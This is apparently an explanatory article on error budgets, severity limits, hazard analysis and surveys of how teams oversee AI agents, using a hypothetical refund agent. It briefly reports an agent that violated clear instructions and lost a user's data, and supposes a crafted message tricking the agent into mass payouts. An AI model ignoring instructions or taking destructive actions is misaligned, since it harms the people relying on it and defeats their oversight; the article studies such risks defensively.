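A company that relies on judgement can act after one serious event, without waiting for enough failures to estimate a rate. But outsiders can't check whether it would make the same decision next time, when a release might be worth more. A rule written in advance can also apply after a single event, and is easier to check. The sample policy, for example, requires a stop after a misdirected payment of more than $1,000.

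### Separate limits by severity

A severity class is a group of failures that have similar consequences and share their own limit. The shop could divide its allowance as follows, using illustrative limits. The last two columns show how much evidence would support each limit with 95% confidence if no failure of that class occurred.

| Class | Example | Limit | Response when exceeded | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a month |
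|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Refund wrong by $50 or less | 9 in 1,000 | Restrict the agent and freeze most changes | About 330 | 10 days |
| Serious | Refund wrong by more than $50, up to $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | A person approves refunds above $50 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| Severe | More than $1,000 to the wrong person, or private data shown to a stranger | 1 in 100,000 | Stop all automatic payments after one failure | 300,000 | 25 years |

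Ten $50 mistakes would now slightly exceed the minor limit, and a single $100,000 mistake would stop all automatic payments. The classes also prevent good monthly results on small refunds from masking poor results on large ones.

The shop should classify a failure by the harm it could easily have done. If the agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account and the bank returns the money because the account is closed, the shop loses nothing. But the same mistake would normally cost $5,000, so it belongs in the severe class. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back after it first appeared to be permanently lost. If the shop classified failures by their final outcome, lucky recoveries would make its agent look safer than it was.

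Monthly counts are noisier for smaller classes. An agent that makes one serious mistake per 1,000 runs on average will make two or more in about 26% of months. The shop could treat the first month over the limit as a reason to look for a common cause, and require approvals only if the next month is also over.

### Budgets weighted by cost

The shop could budget for the total cost of failures instead of their number. If it accepts ten wrong refunds a month at an average of $60 each, its monthly budget is $600. Ten $50 mistakes would use $500 of that, and one $100,000 mistake would use nearly 14 years of the budget.

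No sensible policy would restrict an agent for 14 years. But with a rolling 30-day window, the whole loss drops out of the calculation after a month, even if nobody has fixed the cause. A cost budget can show that a severe failure has happened, but it doesn't help decide how long the response should last.

It also misses rare losses before they occur. Suppose one run in 100,000 leads to a $100,000 mistake, and the agent also makes ten $50 mistakes a month. The expected monthly losses are

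ordinary mistakes: 10 × $50 = $500

rare mistakes: 1,000 × 0.00001 × $100,000 = $1,000

The expected loss is $1,500 a month, but in 99 months out of 100 the shop records only about $500 and appears to be within its $600 budget. Two thirds of the expected loss comes from an event that happens, on average, less than once every eight years.

Some harms have no obvious price. The shop knows what a duplicate refund costs, but it would have to guess the cost of sending one customer's address to another. A points system avoids false precision. With a budget of ten points a month, a minor failure might use one point and a serious one five. A severe failure would use more than ten, so a single one would always exceed the budget.

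### Limits too low to check

The shop will replace the refund agent many times before it can collect enough runs to show that the agent meets the severe limit in the table. To support a rate of one in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 clean runs, which takes 25 years. A single severe failure in that time raises the requirement to about 470,000 runs, or nearly 40 years.

A short record without severe failures is weak evidence that an agent is within this limit. An agent with ten times the allowed rate of severe failures would have a 90% chance of getting through a month without one, and about a 30% chance of getting through a year. An agent exactly at the limit has about an 11% chance of a severe failure in its first year. So the shop can't be sure which of the two agents it has after either a clean year or a single severe failure.

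Some organisations go further and set the limit at zero. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by USENIX, says that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur", including privacy breaches and data loss, which need "error budgets of zero". A zero budget works as a rule for stopping after the first failure, but the rest of the method no longer applies. No failures are allowed for new releases, and the burn rate is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. The budget also gives no warning before the first failure.

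### Making the failure impossible or reversible

The shop can instead change what the agent can do, as Replit and Railway both did after their incidents. Replit moved live data out of the development agent's reach, and Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours. Railway also has its own agent present destructive changes for a person to review. Railway sells hosting to people who use agents, so it has a reason to present the problem as solved, but customers can check whether a deleted database can be restored.

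For refunds, the shop can add payment limits to its automatic checks on price and account. A $200 limit on each automatic payment would cap the cost of ten mistakes at $2,000, but it wouldn't cap the total. If someone found a message that tricked the agent and sent it from a hundred accounts, the agent could still pay out $20,000 in an afternoon. A second, daily limit of $3,000 would stop it after 15 payments of $200.

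These limits work only if the payment system enforces them. Lemkin's agent violated clear instructions, so writing "never refund more than $200" in the prompt would give much weaker protection. The drawback of limits is that customers with a valid claim for $300 must wait for a person.

Making an action reversible helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane raised the alarm within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough, but it would not have helped with an error that took 54 days to find. If the shop holds each refund for a day, it needs to use that day to check the payment or tell the customer the amount.

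The share of an agent's actions that are irreversible varies from job to job, and incident reports can't show it because they describe only the actions that went wrong. The shop can count its own agent's actions. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a month and approves 70% of them, it takes about 4,700 actions. Roughly 3,000 only read or check something, 1,000 are replies, which the shop can correct with a second message, and 700, or 15%, are payments, which may be hard to recover. Only 30 of the payments, or 0.6% of all actions, exceed $200, so the shop can put its strictest controls on a very small part of the agent's work.

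### Hazard analysis at Google

Some of Google's engineers use a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out which controls a system needs. STPA is based on STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The USENIX article says Google's SRE team has adopted STAMP, but a Google page says the company is "exploring" it.

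The analysis starts with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A system can remain in a hazard state for a while before anything goes wrong, which gives engineers time, according to slides from a USENIX conference (2025). Railway's customers were in such a state for at least the eleven days between the support thread and the loss at PocketOS.

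Next, engineers draw the system as a set of control loops, with commands going one way and feedback coming back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, applied here to the refund agent's command to pay.

| How a command can be unsafe | Refund agent | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Refuses a refund that is due | Customers can ask a person to review any refusal |
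| Wrong or inadequate | Pays too much, or pays a stranger | The payment system checks the order and the account |
| Wrong time or order | Pays before the returned goods arrive | Payment requires a delivery record |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keeps paying instalments after the full refund | The payment system keeps a running total |

Finally, they look for situations that could produce each unsafe command, including faulty decisions and faulty feedback. Google's example is a program that reduces the computing quotas of services that don't fully use them. Engineers had put a lot of effort into the program's decisions, but less into the usage figures it relied on. In 2021 it received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and calculated a much smaller quota. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody was notified, and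 the change caused a major outage when it took effect.

This method suits an agent better than listing everything that could go wrong in its reasoning. The refund agent may misread a message in countless ways, but it can affect the outside world only through payments, replies and any other tools the shop gives it. Replies remain difficult because a free-text message can promise almost anything.

Google reports that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that together they found hundreds of scenarios that could have caused harm. It gives no figures for how many outages this prevented or how many of the scenarios ordinary reviews would have found.

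Hazard analysis also does not show how often a mistake happens. It can identify that the agent might refund $20 too little, but the shop must count runs to learn whether this happens five times a month or fifty. The USENIX article acknowledges that error budgets worked well for web services that mostly stored no data, where a failed request did little lasting damage. Small refund errors are similar because they are fairly common and the shop can correct them cheaply. Permissions and payment limits also make a budget more useful by preventing the very large losses that a simple count handles badly.

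The shop can also combine the two methods to make a rare failure easier to test. A limit of one severe payment in 100,000 runs would hold if the agent proposed such a payment less than once in 1,000 runs and the payment system missed fewer than one in 100 of them. The shop can support the first figure with 3,000 runs in which the agent proposes no such payment, and the second with 300 deliberately wrong payments, all of which the system blocks. Collecting this evidence takes three months, while testing the limit directly would take 25 years.

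The calculation assumes the check is no more likely to fail on the payments the agent gets wrong than on the test payments. If the agent and the check both misread foreign currencies, the true rate could be far higher. The 300 test payments therefore need to cover many kinds of mistake, especially those the agent has already made.

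## Surveys and company accounts of error budgets in use

An error budget is useful only if people change their plans when it runs out. A manager who has promised customers a new feature may want to release it anyway, and somebody has to be able to block the release. Surveys and company accounts give some idea of what happens in practice, although most concern web services and come from companies that promote or sell the method.

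### Surveys of reliability targets

*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) is the most detailed survey, but it is six years old. It analysed answers from 572 professionals interested in software development and operations. Google collaborated with the publisher O'Reilly on the report. A third of the respondents worked in the technology industry, and only 7% were site reliability engineers. McCoy and Forsgren don't explain how they recruited respondents, so it is hard to tell whether enthusiasts were more likely to answer.

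Forty-six percent of the respondents used service-level objectives. The share of these users with a year's experience or less is 40% in the report's summary and 44% in a later chapter. Only 12% of those with objectives had them for every service they supported. Another 12% set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no error budget.

Availability was the most common indicator, used by 87%, followed by response time at 69% and error rate at 65%. None of the indicators in the published results measures whether an answer was right, so the survey describes experience with technical failures.

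About 90% of respondents with objectives said they did something when a service missed its target. For 55%, the only response was internal action without disciplinary measures, which could include a release freeze or just an email. More than half rarely or never reviewed their objectives, and only 12% reviewed them after overspending an error budget. McCoy and Forsgren didn't ask how teams used error budgets because not every team has one. Their survey therefore can't show how many teams stopped a release.

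Newer surveys come from companies that sell monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *The observability maturity curve* (2025) reports a market research firm's July 2025 survey of 150 IT managers, all directors or above with responsibility for monitoring. Of these, 89% had objectives of some kind. The 2020 survey included developers and many people at small companies, so comparing the two doesn't show that adoption has doubled.

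Only 39% of the managers said they used objectives to prioritise engineering work. The main uses were tracking contracts with customers, setting alerts and reporting to senior management. Yet 56% said objectives had significantly changed how their teams worked. Both answers could be true, since a team may respond to outages faster without postponing a feature. The 39% figure is more relevant to error budgets, which are meant to help teams prioritise engineering work.

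In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 24% of 418 reliability staff surveyed in July and August 2025 said their team actively used objectives or error budgets to detect or limit slowdowns, compared with 67% who used dashboards or alerts. The question covered only performance, so the 24% figure probably understates the total use of budgets, but it suggests that many engineers rely on other tools when something goes wrong. Only 13% were highly confident that they could monitor the reliability of AI components, and 46% had little or no confidence.

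APMdigest's *SLOs Drive Operational Efficiencies, Visibility and Improved Business Benefits* describes a 2023 survey by Nobl9, which sells software for managing service level objectives. In the survey, 95% of respondents thought objectives helped them make better decisions, and 27% of companies claimed savings of $500,000 or more. Such savings are difficult to verify because they depend on what would have happened without the objectives.

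### Evernote's database outages

McCoy and Forsgren also describe two companies in detail. One is Evernote, a note-taking service with 225 million users, which began setting objectives in April 2017. Its first target was 99.95% availability, which allows 21.6 minutes of downtime in 30 days.

Nearly everything users did in Evernote depended on a database called the Userstore, which had a major outage about every six months. During one series of incidents, it stopped responding properly every morning. Restarting it helped, but it remained unstable until traffic dropped at about 10 a.m. One outage used 600% of the monthly error budget, equivalent to about two hours and ten minutes of complete downtime.

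The engineer responsible for the database wanted to fix the underlying problem but needed more people's time. He showed management how much of the error budget the outages had used, and management funded the work. A few months later, the company had added read-only copies of the database, which cut the load on the original by at least half. The outages did not recur in the following quarter, and the service stayed within its error budget.

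A quarter without major outages is weak evidence that the repair worked, because if such outages occur at random twice a year on average, about 60% of quarters will have none. The reduced load is better evidence, because overload had accompanied the failures. It is harder to tell whether Evernote needed an error budget to make the repair. McCoy and Forsgren think the outages would probably have continued if engineers had been unable to quantify reliability for management. But a list of outages with the hours lost might have persuaded management just as well.

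Evernote's way of measuring failures also had a serious flaw. An outside program requested a page from Evernote every minute and tried again if the first request failed, so it took at least 75 seconds to record a failure. A database that repeatedly failed and recovered could cause users a lot of trouble without using any of the budget. Thousands of users also complained on Twitter about some outages that Evernote considered small, while only a few complained about others that it considered serious. Evernote eventually replaced the test requests with a count of real users' requests.

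At Evernote, the error budget influenced what engineers worked on, and objectives became part of the decision to launch. Evernote now checks whether a new feature meets its objectives in a test environment, because a feature with no important bugs left on the list can still perform too badly to release. Evernote's account doesn't mention a release freeze.

### Schlumberger's 30-day freeze

Schlumberger, which provides technology to the oil and gas industry, adopted a freeze. In May 2018 it began moving software that it had sold on discs to a cloud service. Many of its teams went from one major release a year to a release every two weeks.

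The first objective covered whether customers could open the service's main page, sign in and sign out. All three steps had to succeed. Schlumberger measured them with automated tests run from several parts of the world and with data from real users. After collecting some data, it tightened the target to 99.55%, which allows a little over three hours of downtime a month and was the strictest target in the company.

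When a service uses up its error budget, or nearly does, the team stops releasing new features for 30 days. During the freeze, the team can release only reliability fixes and works through older reliability problems to avoid another freeze. The policy specifies whether the freeze applies to the whole service or just one component. Freezing one component could help the refund agent's shop, which could stop changes to foreign-currency refunds while it continued to improve delivery queries.

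The account doesn't give the number of freezes or compare outages before and after them. According to the account, product managers were also still getting used to the idea. Most had always assumed that they must not break the service, and the reliability team was still trying to bring error budgets into their decisions. The account is good evidence that a large company wrote a strict policy, but it doesn't show how well the company followed the policy when a manager wanted an exception.

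Schlumberger's clearest example of a changed decision involved a program for planning oil fields. Customers trying it out had to upload an Excel file, and the upload worked only 20% to 30% of the time. The product team had sat with customers and seen uploads fail. Once the reliability team measured how often this happened, managers assigned engineers to the problem, and the success rate rose above its objective. This supports counting failures, but an error budget added little, because a 30% success rate would have missed any reasonable target.

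### Why a freeze can seem to work

Both companies had help from the Google team that teaches customers its methods, and Google had a reason to choose successful customers for its report. Schlumberger also changed its delivery method, release schedule and team structure at about the same time, so any later improvement in its service could have several causes.

A company can also overestimate the effect of a release freeze even when its figures are accurate, because it freezes releases after a bad month and the next month is usually better anyway. The refund agent, with a true failure rate of 1%, averages 13 wrong runs in the months when it exceeds its budget of ten. The next month it averages ten, even if the shop does nothing. A freeze with no effect would therefore appear to reduce mistakes by almost a quarter.

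The shop could avoid this error by tossing a coin after each overspend to decide whether to freeze releases, then comparing the months that followed a freeze with those that didn't. If freezes reduced the average from ten wrong runs to eight, the shop would need about 35 overspends in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent exactly on target overspends about five times a year, so the experiment would take 14 years. A company with dozens of agents could do it much faster if their failures were mostly independent.

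### Budgets without enforcement

Stephen Thorne, a Google engineer who advises other companies, listed unenforced error budgets among the common mistakes he had seen, according to InfoQ's 2018 article *Google Explains Why Others Are Doing SRE Wrong*. He argued that objectives need consequences and that reliability engineers need senior management's support to enforce them. The article doesn't cover how common the mistake was or why the companies made it.

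Lack of authority is one plausible reason. McCoy and Forsgren repeat Google's condition that the operations team must be able to stop launches, and add that senior managers must support this. They also suspect that weak executive support keeps some companies from adopting objectives, but their survey didn't cover reasons. If the shop's sales director can overrule the head of customer service whenever a promotion is due, the sample policy will restrict the refund agent only when nobody objects.

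Teams may also disagree about what to measure. In *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, ericmustin reports that practitioners found objectives most useful for products that customers use directly. Fewer teams adopted them for services further from the customer, where they also worked less well. Some practitioners had trouble with who chose the indicators and what data were available. The refund agent serves customers directly, but the payment system behind it may belong to a team with no objective. That team's errors would use up the refund agent's budget, but the shop couldn't use the budget to stop the team's releases.

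Some companies get value from an error budget without using it to control releases. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* explains how the music service uses error budgets to decide when to wake an engineer. SoundCloud follows Google's alert rules closely but adds an alert for using 10% of the budget in a day, and it sends each alert to the team that owns the failing service. Contrary to Google's advice, it also waits two minutes before the fastest alert fires, because a few early errors could otherwise set off every alert for a service that has just started receiving traffic. The post covers only alerts, so SoundCloud may also have a release freeze that it doesn't describe.

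Setting a target can also show a team that it is doing unnecessary work. In one of Thorne's examples, an organisation wanted to speed up a system that prepared recommendations for its website. But users saw the recommendations only when they returned to the site, on average six hours later. Processing all recommendations within six hours was therefore a good enough objective, and three engineers who had each spent half their time on the problem were free for other work. The example is fairly convincing because the decision follows directly from how people used the site.

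### How teams control agents now

The best evidence on current practice with agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some of the percentages are based on far fewer answers.

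| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| A language model judges outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 |
| Main users are the company's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| Team evaluates its agent without a benchmark | 75% | 20 |

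The last row comes from the interviews. With only 31 answers, the true share of teams that rely on human checks could be anywhere from 57% to 86% by chance alone. The sample also wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through events and courses on agents at Berkeley and found interviewees partly through their own contacts. Funders included Google, Amazon, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and some of the authors work at the last two. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence about a fast-moving field, and agents may well run for longer without a person now.

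When asked about their biggest challenge, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and the ability to handle more traffic as well as reliability, so fewer than 38% may have meant reliability. The interviews give more direct evidence that reliability was a challenge. Teams described errors that became more common as tasks grew more complex, and several had to rely on expert review because they had no suitable tests.

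Before they know an agent's failure rate, most of these teams limit the harm it can do. One agent can read data about a live system and write bug reports, but cannot change anything. Others make changes in an isolated copy, where a program checks the changes first. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave their agents a planned sequence of tasks. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and it did so in an isolated environment.

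These fixed limits partly serve the same purpose as the error budget in the sample policy. The shop's policy takes autonomy away after too many mistakes, while many of these teams never grant that autonomy. None of the paper's 13 main findings is about reliability targets or error budgets, so they can't show whether any team relaxed its limits after a good record.

Teams with human reviewers already have much of what they would need for an error budget. If an expert approves or rejects every proposed action, the share of approvals is a rough measure of correctness that takes almost no extra work to record, though it misses mistakes that reviewers approve. Some teams also divide the work in the way that suits the refund agent. A model judge sends low-confidence outputs to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

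With other agents, teams discover mistakes too late. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from health insurers, and the team learns about mistakes through lost money or delayed approvals, so a monthly error budget for that agent would always be partly out of date.

Many teams would also struggle to choose a target. Only 39% compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. An agent that gets 99% of refunds right is an improvement if the shop's staff used to get 2% wrong, but it makes five times as many mistakes as they did if they got 0.2% wrong.

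The interviews support one part of Google's reasoning, that changes are risky. A newer model can break prompts and tests built around the old one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside it. Pan and colleagues don't estimate what share of failures such changes cause.

### Paying customers for mistakes

A missed target is harder to ignore if it costs money. In the 2020 survey, 31% of respondents with objectives gave service credits to all users after missing one. Suppose the shop rented its refund agent from a supplier that promised a credit for any month with more than ten wrong runs. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the supplier would owe a credit in about 42% of months. It would need a failure rate of about 0.6% to keep that share below 5%. The supplier would probably raise its price or promise less.

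If the supplier paid for each mistake, the amount it owed would depend less on chance. At $60 per wrong refund, it would owe an average of $600 a month at a 1% failure rate and $1,200 at 2%. Either contract has to specify who checks the runs and how many they check. If the shop reported only the mistakes that customers complained about, the supplier would pay for perhaps a tenth of all mistakes, and its agent would appear far more reliable than it is.

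Insurance could suit rare, expensive mistakes whose frequency a single shop can't measure. An insurer with 100 similar shops would see 100,000 runs a month, enough to check the shop's limit for severe failures in three months instead of 25 years. But if all 100 shops used the same model, one bad update could produce claims from all of them in the same week. The insurer would then have to limit its payouts or hold large reserves, and the shops would pay for this in their premiums.
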